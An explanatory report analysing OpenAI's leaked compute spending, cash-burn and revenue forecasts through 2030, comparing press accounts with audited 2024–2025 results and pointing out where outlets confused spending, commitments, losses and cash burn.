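# OpenAI's leaked compute spending projections through 2030

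## What was leaked and what the figures measure

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, rents most of the computing power that runs its products from other companies. Since 2024, newspapers have reported on confidential forecasts in which OpenAI tells investors and suppliers what it expects to spend, earn and lose up to 2030. The July 2026 version, a presentation for a computing deal, puts spending on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030 at about $856 billion, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). For 2026 alone, OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash, roughly 80% more than it had forecast, according to *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, December 1, 2026).

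The larger figure is OpenAI's projected spending on computing, and the smaller one is its projected cash burn, which is the money it spends beyond what it receives from customers. Much of the coverage has confused the two kinds of figure.

### Why OpenAI rents its servers and orders them early

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. It comes from servers with specialized chips, housed in data centers that OpenAI mostly doesn't own. The largest part of OpenAI's compute spending is server rental, the fees it pays cloud providers to use their servers.

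A data center's owner pays for the building, the power connection and the chips before anyone uses them, while a tenant pays over the course of the contract and the landlord does the borrowing. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, described OpenAI's policy as "keeping the balance sheet light, partnering rather than owning", with contracts that leave some room to change providers and hardware. The policy has exceptions. Six months later, in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Friar wrote that the company could "own, partner, or buy", and OpenAI's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* cites a site in Georgia as an example of a data center the company designs itself.

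OpenAI's compute spending covers training, which produces a model and includes research experiments along the way, and inference, which runs the finished model for users. In its February 2026 forecast, OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026, about $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion through 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, which relayed reporting from The Information. The forecast for training and running models together was $665 billion through 2030, which leaves about $225 billion, a third of the total, for inference. The little public information on actual payments shows a similar split. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reported from audited accounts that OpenAI's 2025 expenses with Microsoft included $10.59 billion of research and development, which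 Zitron takes to be mostly training, and $6.05 billion under cost of revenue, the category that covers the cost of serving customers.

The split matters because inference costs grow with use, and at least some of that use brings in revenue. OpenAI pays for training before it can sell the new model's capabilities, so it could cut training if money ran short, at the risk of falling behind its competitors. The Decoder reported that inference costs quadrupled in 2025 because demand exceeded the capacity OpenAI had ordered, and the company had to buy more expensive capacity at short notice. Its adjusted gross margin fell from 40% to 33%, against a target of 46%. This margin is OpenAI's own calculation of the share of revenue left after the cost of running the models, before paying for training or salaries.

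Buying computing capacity at short notice is expensive, and sometimes none is available. OpenAI signed for 3.2 gigawatts of electricity at the Georgia site in July 2026, but the first few hundred megawatts should arrive in 2028 and construction runs to 2032, according to 李 in *云支出目标狂飙至7500亿美元！OpenAI豪掷超300亿美元建数据中心，推出Presence平台进军企业软件市场*. The company therefore has to guess its needs years ahead, and by Friar's account it has guessed too low. Friar told investors at a Goldman Sachs conference in September 2025 that OpenAI was "massively compute constrained", The Information reported. It regularly held back new features and models, or deliberately slowed some products, because it lacked servers.

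Friar had already given examples in March 2025, in a talk transcribed as Goldman Sachs' *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar on the race to build artificial general intelligence*. The video generator Sora was ready in February or March 2024 but did not come out until almost December. Deep Research, a tool that writes research reports, was at first missing from the business version of ChatGPT. Friar blamed decisions made two or three years earlier, when nobody involved had imagined how fast the need for compute would grow.

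In the same talk, Friar called the story of the shortage "my investor pitch". OpenAI did publicly limit ChatGPT's image features when usage jumped in March 2025, so her remark is no reason to think the shortage was invented. But unmet demand for a free or low-priced product is weak evidence of how much compute customers would buy at a price that covers its cost, which is what a forecast to 2030 depends on. *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in November 2025 that having too little computing power was a more likely and more serious risk than having too much. By then, the company's plans included almost $100 billion for backup capacity.

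### How the forecasts reached the press

The figures come from documents and unnamed sources. According to Smith, OpenAI shared financial documents with investors in the summer of 2025, and The Wall Street Journal obtained them. The $856 billion figure comes from the presentation for a computing deal, which was intended for a business partner and not necessarily a shareholder. *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030, source says* (Babu and Rooprai, 2026), a Reuters story, cites one unnamed source, as does Bloomberg's *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026). The December report of a $45 billion burn cites "people familiar with the company's financials".

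OpenAI has not published most of these documents, so readers see only a handful of numbers chosen by reporters. They very often see them second-hand, because the original stories are paywalled and other outlets retell them. Those outlets sometimes acknowledge the limits of their information. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, noted that The Next Web had not independently verified the December figures. Bloomberg's Wong (2025), in *OpenAI says spending to rise to $115 billion through 2029*, noted that The Information had not said how or when shareholders learned of the forecast.

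Readers can still check whether the yearly figures add up to the total, and they can compare forecasts for past years with the accounts for those years. The accounts for 2025 are unusually solid evidence because Zitron saw the audited documents and the Financial Times independently verified them. Agreement between newspapers is weaker evidence than it looks. Reuters and Bloomberg both reported the $600 billion figure on February 20, 2026, after CNBC had broken the story, and they could have spoken to the same person.

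Readers cannot check the prices and customer numbers the forecast assumes, whether the figure is a central estimate or an ambitious case, or exactly which costs a line includes. Stan raised this last problem about the rise from $600 billion to $856 billion. The February figure covered "compute", while the July figure covered computing power and infrastructure, so part of the increase may be due to a change of definition.

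OpenAI's own interests also affect how far the figures can be trusted. In February 2026 it was seeking more than $100 billion from investors and preparing to list its shares. In December it was still trying to close a $20 billion round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had given investors more time, as Dina reported. A company raising money gains from forecasting fast revenue growth, but less obviously from admitting that costs have overrun. That is a reason to give the $45 billion figure more credence than the accompanying forecast that revenue would triple to about $105 billion in 2027. This reasoning applies less well to the July presentation, because a supplier of computing would welcome a customer that plans to spend $856 billion.

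The Reuters story shows that even accurate figures can flatter a company when they are compared with selected forecasts. Its source said that OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13 billion had beaten a projection of $10 billion, and that its cash outlay of $8 billion had come in under a target of $9 billion. The $9 billion target comes from the forecast of the third quarter of 2025. At about that time OpenAI already expected $13 billion of revenue, and according to The Decoder it beat its own forecast by just $100 million. The early 2025 forecast was for an outlay of about $7 billion, which OpenAI exceeded. The source seems to have used an older forecast for revenue and a newer one for cash, and each choice made the company look better.

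### Four measures that headlines confuse

Compute spending is the bill for computing over a stated period. It says nothing about where the money comes from.

A commitment is a contract or announced agreement to buy compute in future, often over many years and sometimes with conditions. OpenAI's best-known total is $1.4 trillion, which Smith reported as covering eight years. In February 2026, the company told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030, and Ghaffary set this figure beside the earlier one. The two totals cover different periods, since eight years from late 2025 run to 2033, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI cut its plans by more than half. Some commitments are also firmer than others. The chip maker Nvidia told investors in November 2025 that there was "no assurance" its announced agreement with OpenAI would lead to a contract, as American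 Bazaar reported.

Operating loss is costs minus revenue under accounting rules, which count non-cash costs such as pay in shares. Cash burn, also called negative free cash flow, is the amount by which the cash leaving a company in a year exceeds the cash its business brings in. The two can differ widely. For example, a hypothetical company has revenue of 10, which customers pay in full within the year. Its compute bill is 12, of which 3 is due next year, and its staff cost 5, of which 2 is paid in shares. Its operating loss is 7, and its cash burn is 2.

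| | Under accounting rules | In cash |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 | 10 |
| Compute | −12 | −9 |
| Staff | −5 | −3 |
| Result | operating loss of 7 | cash burn of 2 |

A newspaper could accurately report that this company spends 12 on compute, has costs of 17, loses 7 or burns 2. If it also signs a contract to rent servers for a total of 60 over the following five years, its commitments rise by 60, but the figures in the table don't change. A funding gap is the money a company must still raise to pay its planned costs, so if this company starts the year with 1 in the bank, its funding gap is 1. It also still owes the 3 it put off, which will add to next year's cash burn.

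OpenAI's own figures follow this pattern, with an audited operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025 and a cash burn of about $8 billion. According to Zitron, the company owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of that year, the same kind of item as the 3 in the table. The distinction also helps explain why the compute total in the July 2026 presentation was higher than in February, while the cash burn for 2026 to 2030 was $278 billion, down from $305 billion in a May forecast. Stan said partners finance much of the construction, so OpenAI pays for it later as rent. Higher expected revenue probably also lowered the projected burn, as the revenue forecast for 2030 had risen from just over $280 billion in February to $350 billion.

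### Two misreadings

In February 2026 The Information reported in one sentence that OpenAI would burn more than twice as much cash through 2030 as it had previously predicted and would spend $665 billion on running and training its AI. The headline gave the extra cash burn as $111 billion. Some retellings mistook the $665 billion in spending for cash burn. CreatiAI's *OpenAI's $665 Billion Gamble* (2026) called it the "cumulative cash burn forecast", and Winsome Marketing's *OpenAI Just Added $111B to its Cash Burn Forecast* made the same mistake.

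The yearly figures are too small for $665 billion to be the total cash burn. The Decoder, which got the distinction right, listed a burn of $25 billion in 2026, $57 billion in 2027, $85 billion in 2028 and $51 billion in 2029, followed by an inflow of $39 billion in 2030. The four years of burn add up to $218 billion, about a third of $665 billion. Winsome Marketing printed the figures for 2026, 2027 and 2030 next to its total, which would be correct only if OpenAI burned about $600 billion in 2028 and 2029 combined.

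The other misreading treats OpenAI's 2025 cash burn of $8 billion as its total costs, which were $34 billion. Babu and Rooprai wrote that the company "spent $8 billion" that year, and Business Today's *OpenAI Plans $600 Billion Compute Spend Ahead Of IPO* (2026) turned this into "keeping costs under control at $8 billion". With revenue of $13 billion, costs that low would have meant a profit of $5 billion. The $34 billion total appears both in the accounts Zitron saw and in the Financial Times figures that Stan (2026) repeated in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

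This usage had already appeared in September 2025. Wong called $115 billion of cash burn through 2029 OpenAI's "spending", and a few lines later gave computing costs of more than $150 billion from 2025 through 2030. The extra year hardly explains how computing costs alone could exceed all spending by more than $35 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* also switched from "burn" to "spending" and "costs" within a paragraph, although the plus and minus signs in its table only make sense for cash flow. Smith subtracted $13 billion of expected sales from $22 billion of expected spending for 2025 and called the $9 billion difference a "net loss"; the audited operating loss for that year was more than twice as large.

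## How the spending and cash forecasts changed

OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending has grown several-fold in less than two years. In October 2024, its documents implied between $120 billion and $160 billion for the rest of the decade. The July 2026 presentation projected $856 billion over five years. The cash burn forecasts also rose, except for one small decrease in the summer of 2026. The table lists each forecast by the date it became public.

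| Became public | First reported by | Compute total and years | Cash burn and years | First cash-positive year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 9, 2024 | The Information | $120–160 billion to the end of the decade (implied) | losses of $44 billion, 2023–2028 | 2029 (first profit) |
| April 23, 2025 | The Information | – | $46 billion, 2025–2028 | 2029 |
| September 5, 2025 | The Information | over $150 billion through 2030, probably inference only | $115 billion, 2025–2029 | 2030 |
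| September 19, 2025 | The Information | $450 billion of server rental, 2025–2030 | – | – |
| February 2026 | The Information | $665 billion on training and inference, through 2030 | $179 billion net, 2026–2030 (sum of yearly figures) | 2030 |
| February 20, 2026 | CNBC, then Reuters and Bloomberg | about $600 billion of compute, through 2030 | – | – |
| July 2026 | Wall Street Journal | about $750 billion on computing power, through 2030 | – | – |
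| September 18, 2026 (July presentation) | Financial Times | about $856 billion on computing power and infrastructure, 2026–2030 | $278 billion, 2026–2030 (about $305 billion in a May forecast) | – |
| December 1, 2026 | The Information | – | $45 billion in 2026, $40 billion in 2027 | – |

### October 2024 and April 2025

The oldest forecast still circulates as news. *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026* (Weinberg, 2024) reported that OpenAI expected no profit until 2029. *OpenAI Must Scale a Massive Money Mountain* (Siegler) quoted the same forecast as putting losses at $44 billion from 2023 to 2028, excluding stock compensation, and total spending at more than $200 billion through the end of the decade. Training and running models would take 60% to 80% of that spending each year, which comes to $120 billion to $160 billion on a total of $200 billion.

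PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* later presented the same figures as "a new report". It put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at an estimated $4 billion, which was the figure for 2024. Particle.news' *OpenAI’s $1.4 Trillion AI Buildout Faces New $14 Billion Loss Projection* made the same mistake, and its headline pairs the old loss projection with a spending figure from late 2025. By then OpenAI was telling investors it would burn $17 billion in 2026.

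The $44 billion isn't directly comparable to the later cash figures, because losses and cash burn can differ widely. OpenAI burned only $340 million in the first half of 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show*, although it expected a loss of about $5 billion for the year. Siegler suspected that Microsoft credits, which OpenAI could use instead of cash to pay for servers, explained part of the difference.

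The first cash forecast, which came out in April 2025, projected that OpenAI would burn $46 billion over four years and have positive cash flow in 2029. Secondhand reports give different amounts for 2029. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to grow revenue from $4 billion to $174 billion* gave nearly $12 billion, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expects New Products to Drive Revenue to $125 Billion in 2029* gave about $2 billion.

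The earlier forecast almost certainly had OpenAI generating $12 billion in cash in 2029, not $2 billion. In September, The Information described the new forecast, a burn of $115 billion through 2029, as about $80 billion higher than before. With $12 billion coming in that year, the old total was $34 billion and the increase was $81 billion, whereas with $2 billion the old total was $44 billion and the increase only $71 billion. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forecasts Spending Will Jump to $115 Billion Through 2029* (2025) printed both the $2 billion figure and an increase of nearly $80 billion, which are inconsistent.

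### September 2025

The September 5 report also included a compute figure of more than $150 billion. Wong took this to be all of OpenAI's computing costs from 2025 through 2030, while The Decoder took it to cover only inference. Two weeks later, The Information reported that OpenAI had already projected $350 billion of server rental for the same years (relayed by Kachwala and Bajwa in *OpenAI to spend $100 billion over five years on backup servers*). The rental projection is more than twice the $150 billion figure, so The Decoder's reading is much more likely. It would leave roughly $200 billion of the rental for training and other uses.

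A further $100 billion for backup servers was reported on September 19, bringing the total to $450 billion. The servers were meant to absorb sudden jumps in usage and support future training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans $100 billion in extra spending on reserve servers*. OpenAI's executives called them "monetizable", meaning they would bring in revenue not yet in the projections, through either research breakthroughs or greater use of the products.

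Kachwala and Bajwa also gave an average of about $85 billion a year over the next five years, or $425 billion in total. The $450 billion figure covers six years, so the remaining $25 billion is presumably the rental bill for 2025.

### The yearly figures behind the headlines

The Decoder published The Information's yearly cash figures for three forecasts, made at different times, side by side. The table below lists them in billions of dollars, with a minus sign for cash burn, and adds two rows of sums.

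| Year | Forecast of early 2025 | Forecast of September 2025 | Forecast of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 2025 | −7 | −9 | −8 |
| 2026 | −8 | −17 | −25 |
| 2027 | −20 | −35 | −57 |
| 2028 | −11 | −47 | −85 |
| 2029 | +12 | −8 | −51 |
| 2030 | +41 | +38 | +39 |
| Sum 2025–2029 | −34 | −116 | −226 |
| Sum 2026–2030 | +14 | −69 | −179 |

The sum for 2025 to 2029 reproduces the September headline. It goes from 34 to 116, an increase of 82, which matches "$80 billion more" allowing for rounding. (Some of the yearly figures are themselves uncertain by a billion or two. Jaiswal (2025), in *OpenAI expects business to burn $115 billion through 2029, The Information reports*, has $45 billion for 2028 where The Decoder has $47 billion.)

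The $111 billion increase in projected cash burn through 2030, reported in February, comes from the later years. Projected net burn for 2026 to 2030 rose from $69 billion to $179 billion, an increase of $110 billion. Counting only the years with a burn, 2026 to 2029, the total rose from $107 billion to $218 billion, an increase of $111 billion. Both totals fit The Information's statement that the burn had more than doubled. The increases are nearly the same because the 2030 forecast barely changed, but the choice of total affects comparisons with later forecasts. The $179 billion net figure is the comparable one for the July presentation, which covers 2026 to 2030 as a whole.

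In early 2025, OpenAI expected to take in $14 billion more than it spent over those five years. Its forecast cash burn for 2028 then rose from $11 billion to $47 billion to $85 billion. All three versions projected positive cash flow of around $40 billion in 2030, even though projected compute spending grew by hundreds of billions of dollars across those versions. With each revision, OpenAI must have raised its 2030 revenue forecast enough to cover the added costs. That makes the 2030 figure look more like a target than an estimate, though the three similar results could also be a coincidence.

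In September 2025, OpenAI moved its forecast for its first cash-positive year from 2029 to 2030, and it kept that date in February 2026. Fortune (2025) gave the year as "2029 or 2030" in November. It warned that actual spending would probably be higher than the documents showed because they predated OpenAI's latest computing deals, and the February forecast did project higher spending.

### The February reset

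In late 2025, Altman announced $1.4 trillion in spending to pay for 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, which CGTN compared to the power consumption of roughly 25 million American homes. February's figure of $600 billion looked like a retreat by comparison, and Stan wrote that OpenAI had presented it as a moderation.

Both February figures are higher than OpenAI's confidential September 2025 forecast of $450 billion for server rental. The $600 billion figure is a third more, and The Information's $665 billion is almost half more. Part of the rise may come from a wider definition of compute spending. The $450 billion excluded nearly $100 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on its own data centers and chips, which the February figures might include. Adding that money brings the September total to about $550 billion, still less than either February figure.

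Reports in February gave both $600 billion and $665 billion, and nobody has explained the difference. It may come from rounding, or The Information's figure may include training costs other than servers. A different starting year would not account for the full $65 billion, because the accounts that Zitron reported show only about $17 billion of computing costs at Microsoft in 2025.

The reset also didn't last. The $856 billion in the July presentation is close to the $875 billion that would be spent in the first five years if Altman's $1.4 trillion were spread evenly over eight. The comparison is loose, since construction tends to start slowly and his total may include costs that fall on partners.

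### Two totals in July 2026

In July, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had raised its projected spending on computing power through 2030 from roughly $600 billion earlier in the year to around $750 billion, as quoted by OODA Loop (2026). The presentation OpenAI prepared that month projected $856 billion. The $106 billion difference could reflect newer contracts or a broader category of spending.

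The labels do little to explain the difference between the $750 billion and $856 billion figures. The presentation's line was for computing power and infrastructure, which OpenAI expected to be its largest single expense, according to 金融界's *OpenAI预计未来五年将烧掉近2800亿美元现金 收入将增长10倍* (2026). But journalists use such terms loosely. Quartz (2026) described the Journal's $750 billion as spending on "computing infrastructure", while Semafor's *OpenAI to spend more on data centers* (2026) described it as spending on data centers. The difference is about as large as the sum OpenAI had set aside in September 2025 for its own data centers and chips, so the $750 billion may cover rented capacity and the $856 billion may add what OpenAI builds itself. No published document confirms this.

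The safest comparison is between $600 billion and $750 billion, a rise of 25% in five months, because the Journal's source compared those two numbers. Stan's figure of 43%, for a rise from $600 billion to $856 billion, is an upper estimate.

The forecasts for compute spending and cash burn both rose between February and July. Projected net burn for 2026 to 2030 went from $179 billion in February to about $305 billion in May, then fell to $278 billion in July. The July figure was still about $100 billion higher than the one OpenAI had shown investors in February. Cash burn seemed to fall as compute spending rose only because Stan compared July's compute forecast with February's but its cash forecast with May's.

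### December 2026

OpenAI's 2026 cash burn exceeded the February forecast of $25 billion by 80% (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*). The May and July forecasts must also have included figures for 2026, but those figures haven't been made public. The company may already have known about some of the overrun by December.

OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, a total of $85 billion. In February it expected to burn $25 billion and $57 billion, a total of $82 billion. The December figures mostly change the timing of the cash burn, with $20 billion more in 2026 and $17 billion less in 2027.

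Between February and December, OpenAI's combined revenue forecast for 2026 and 2027 rose from $92 billion to about $140 billion. If it takes in $48 billion more and still burns $3 billion more, it must be planning to spend roughly $51 billion more. By December it had already spent most of the money for 2026, but the 2027 half of the calculation depends on revenue it has yet to earn.

If the July total of $278 billion still holds, subtracting the $85 billion now projected through 2027 leaves a net burn of $193 billion for 2028 to 2030, about twice the $97 billion in the February forecast. Most of the deterioration since February would then fall in those three years, for which no newer yearly figures are public.

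### Why the forecasts rose

Compute accounts for most of the February increase. OpenAI also raised its revenue forecast by about 27%, which adds roughly $145 billion to the September figures for 2026 to 2030. Cash burn still grew by $110 billion, so planned spending must have grown by around $255 billion. The compute total rose by $215 billion, from $450 billion to $665 billion. These totals don't cover exactly the same costs and years, so the share is only approximate, but other expenses such as staff can't have been the main cause. The $20 billion of extra stock pay that OpenAI planned in September 2025 doesn't use cash.

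OpenAI's forecasts for training seem to have grown faster than those for inference. Its forecast for training in 2026 rose from about $10 billion in October 2024 (with another $5 billion for research) to $19 billion in September 2025 and $32 billion in February 2026. The February forecast for training through 2030 was nearly $440 billion. The September rental figures left roughly $200 billion for training, or $300 billion if all the backup servers went to it. The forecast for inference rose from over $150 billion to about $225 billion.

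After inference costs quadrupled in 2025, OpenAI also lowered its gross margin expectations for later years. The February forecast assumed margins of 52% to 67%, whereas OpenAI had previously aimed for 70% by 2029. Lower margins leave less cash from the same sales to pay for training.

The backup servers may explain a large part of the $111 billion increase in February. The $115 billion burn forecast came out two weeks before the news of the extra $100 billion for these servers, and it isn't clear whether the forecast already included that spending. If it didn't, adding it would account for most of the increase.

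The stated cause of the July increase was new agreements with cloud providers. This increase is harder to reverse than February's, because OpenAI can scale back a training plan on its own but has to negotiate with the provider to get out of a contract. The Journal's report, as OODA Loop quoted it, described cloud spending as a source of tension between Altman and Friar ahead of the planned share listing. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, wrote that the increase was meant to give OpenAI's models an advantage while companies compete for scarce computing power.

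By December, OpenAI was spending cash on the contracts. It burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to 杨, which leaves about $41 billion of the forecast $45 billion for the other three quarters, or nearly $14 billion a quarter. 杨 attributed the outflow to large compute purchases and to hardware development, including a custom AI chip code-named Jalapeno and a consumer device. 界面's *OpenAI据悉预计今年现金消耗将飙升至450亿美元，远高于年初预期* (2026) also listed infrastructure construction. Neither source gave amounts for these items, so it is unclear how much of the extra $20 billion is for rented servers and how much is for products that OpenAI has yet to sell.

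## Revenue against spending: forecasts, accounts and contracts

Each time OpenAI raised its spending plans, it also raised its revenue forecast. Its forecast for 2030 revenue was $174 billion in April 2025, about $200 billion that autumn, just over $280 billion in February 2026 and $350 billion in July 2026. Its accounts show how far results from the first years have supported these forecasts, and its contracts with suppliers show how much of the spending it has already committed to.

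### Revenue forecasts

At first, OpenAI raised its forecasts mostly for the distant years. In February 2026 it expected revenue of $30 billion for that year and $62 billion for 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030*. In documents from the summer of 2025, it had forecast cash burn of $17 billion and $35 billion for those years, which Fortune reported as 57% of revenue in both. That implies revenue of about $30 billion and $61 billion, almost the same as in the February forecast. Nearly all of the 27% that OpenAI added to its five-year revenue forecast in February must therefore fall in 2028 to 2030, so nobody can check it soon.

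The forecast for 2027 changed later. In December, OpenAI expected about $35 billion for 2026 and $105 billion for 2027, Dina reported, citing The Information. The table shows revenue in billions of dollars and, in the last two columns, cash burn as a share of revenue.

| Forecast | Revenue 2026 | Revenue 2027 | Revenue 2030 | Burn 2026 | Burn 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer and autumn 2025 | 30 (implied) | 61 (implied) | about 200 | 57% | 57% |
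| February 2026 | 30 | 62 | over 280 | 83% | 92% |
| July 2026 | 36 | – | 350 | – | – |
| December 2026 | 35 | 105 | – | 129% | 38% |

In the December forecast, cash burn falls from 129% of revenue to 38% in a single year. In dollars, it falls only from $45 billion to $40 billion, so the improvement depends almost entirely on revenue tripling.

In February, OpenAI expected its consumer and business products to contribute roughly equally to revenue, according to the newsletter Think Intelligence. That would be about $140 billion each in 2030. The business side has grown faster since then. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that it had doubled in the third quarter of 2026 and brought in more than half of revenue, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). On the consumer side, OpenAI hopes to earn more from advertising in ChatGPT. Advertising revenue had reached an annual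 rate of $3 billion by December, according to 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*.

### Compute would take all the revenue

The July presentation projects revenue of $840 billion from 2026 to 2030 and spending of about $856 billion on computing power and infrastructure, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*, which summarized the Financial Times report. OpenAI would spend about $1.02 on computing power and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue, before staff costs.

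The ratio of compute spending to revenue was about the same in earlier forecasts. The February forecast raised revenue by 27%, or roughly $145 billion, which implies that the five-year total rose from about $540 billion to $680 billion. February's compute total was $665 billion, or 98 cents per dollar of revenue. The September 2025 plan also comes to about 98 cents, excluding rent for 2025 and including the nearly $100 billion for OpenAI's own data centers and chips.

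All three ratios are close to 1, which would fit a planning method in which OpenAI assumes that revenue grows in proportion to compute. If so, the revenue forecast isn't independent evidence that the company can afford the compute, because the forecast is based on the decision to buy it. The similarity may also be a coincidence, since the totals don't cover exactly the same costs.

OpenAI forecasts that $350 billion of the $840 billion in revenue, or 42%, will come in 2030. If revenue that year reached only the $280 billion forecast in February and costs stayed the same, the five-year burn would rise from $278 billion to about $348 billion. Lower sales would reduce inference costs somewhat, but OpenAI couldn't easily cancel servers it had already rented.

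Compute spending exceeds revenue by $16 billion in the July figures, which leaves $262 billion of the burn for everything else. This covers cash salaries, marketing, offices and device development, minus interest and any money customers pay in advance. It averages $52 billion a year, about three times what OpenAI spent in 2025 on everything other than Microsoft's charges. That isn't extravagant for a company that plans to increase its revenue 27-fold from 2025 to 2030.

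### What partner financing can explain

Stan attributes the lower burn to partner financing, which lets OpenAI pay later. Suppose a data center with its chips costs 50 and opens at the start of 2029. If OpenAI builds it, the company pays 50 before the opening. If a partner borrows the money to build it and OpenAI rents the site for 13 a year over five years, OpenAI pays 26 by the end of 2030 and 39 afterwards. The total rises from 50 to 65 to cover the partner's interest and profit, but the burn through 2030 falls by 24.

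Rent that OpenAI pays by 2030 counts both as compute spending and as cash leaving the company. Partner financing can therefore make the two differ only if the $856 billion includes costs that OpenAI doesn't pay in cash by then, such as a partner's construction costs or deferred bills. If it does, the $262 billion for everything else is too low. If it doesn't, higher revenue has to explain the lower burn in the July figures. The five-year revenue forecast rose by about $160 billion between February and July, but the forecast from May, when the burn stood at $305 billion, isn't public in enough detail to settle the question.

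The borrowing by OpenAI's partners is well documented. By November 2025 the cloud company Oracle had sold $18 billion of bonds to pay for its commitments to OpenAI, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025). Analysts at KeyBanc expected Oracle to need $100 billion of debt over four years. The $100 billion probably included a $38 billion debt package for data centers that the developer Vantage is building for Oracle in Texas and Wisconsin. Many of the partners' loans went to special purpose vehicles, which are separate companies that hold a project and its debts.

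鲍 and 张 report in *OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足”* that Oracle had negative free cash flow of $23.7 billion and capital spending of $55.7 billion in a single quarter. Oracle expects to spend about $70 billion in the whole of the next fiscal year, so these figures probably cover a full year. In November 2026 Oracle announced that it had secured all the money for its current round of investment, some of it from its own vendors, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026). This makes a lack of credit at Oracle less likely to delay OpenAI's servers in the near term, but it also means that Oracle and its lenders will carry much of the loss if OpenAI can't pay the rent.

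### The audited accounts

The most reliable figures come from the audited accounts that Zitron published in June 2026 and the Financial Times verified. The amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
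| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.00 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |
| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | 5.09 | 38.53 |

Revenue grew 3.5-fold and costs grew 2.7-fold, but costs started from a much higher level, so the operating loss more than doubled. Microsoft charged OpenAI $17.2 billion in 2025, half of OpenAI's total costs. Those charges made up about 80% of the cost of revenue and 55% of research and development spending.

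The $38.5 billion net loss that Zitron emphasized is a poor measure of what OpenAI spends. Much of it comes from a $41.55 billion loss on "convertible interests and warrant liability", which are claims that investors could exchange for a stake in the company. These claims rose in value as OpenAI did, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss even though no money changes hands. With interest and other small items, the total net loss came to $60.35 billion. The accounts then assign $21.8 billion of it to other owners. This step only divides the loss between groups of owners, although Zitron described it as removing costs.

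The cash burn was much smaller than the operating loss. Reports put it at about $8 billion, and *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026) repeated a Financial Times figure of $8.5 billion. Pay in shares must account for much of the $12 billion to $13 billion difference. It had risen to $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the 2025 total was probably below $10 billion. Any part of the $3.64 billion owed to Microsoft that was new in 2025 also contributed to the difference.

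The unpaid bills also complicate the comparison with the September 2025 forecast, which OpenAI beat slightly on revenue and by about $1 billion on cash burn. If OpenAI had paid Microsoft everything it owed by December 31, it would have burned about $12 billion. The $1 billion difference is therefore too small to count as good cost control. The unpaid bills don't show that OpenAI delayed payment to meet its target, because some bills are always outstanding at the end of a year.

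The clear miss was in the adjusted gross margin, 33% against a target of 46%, a shortfall worth $1.7 billion on the year's revenue.

In the audited accounts, revenue minus cost of revenue is $5.57 billion, a margin of 43%. OpenAI's own figure of 33% would require costs of about $8.8 billion, so its calculation seems to include roughly $1.3 billion that the accounts list elsewhere. The most likely candidate is the cost of serving free ChatGPT users, which a company can treat as marketing. OpenAI's sales and marketing expenses for 2025 included $527 million in charges from Microsoft. If all of that was for free users' inference, it would explain about two fifths of the difference.

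This can't be the whole explanation, because in 2024 OpenAI's adjusted margin was higher than the audited one, at 40% against 28%. Between the two years the audited margin rose by 14 points and the adjusted margin fell by 7. OpenAI may have changed how it divides computing costs between running models and research, or it may leave out different items in different years. Until it publishes the calculation, its margin forecasts of 52% to 67% for later years can't be compared with the accounts.

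### The 2026 results

OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The Financial Times reported a third-quarter loss of about $13.5 billion, which includes $2.6 billion of share-based pay that the adjusted figure leaves out.

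The adjusted operating margin improved from −150% to −109%. The revenue and losses imply that adjusted costs rose from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion, or about $1.24 for each extra dollar of revenue. The margin improved because costs had previously averaged $2.50 per dollar of revenue, but the loss still grew. To reduce the loss, OpenAI has to add more revenue than costs, which it didn't do in its best quarter so far.

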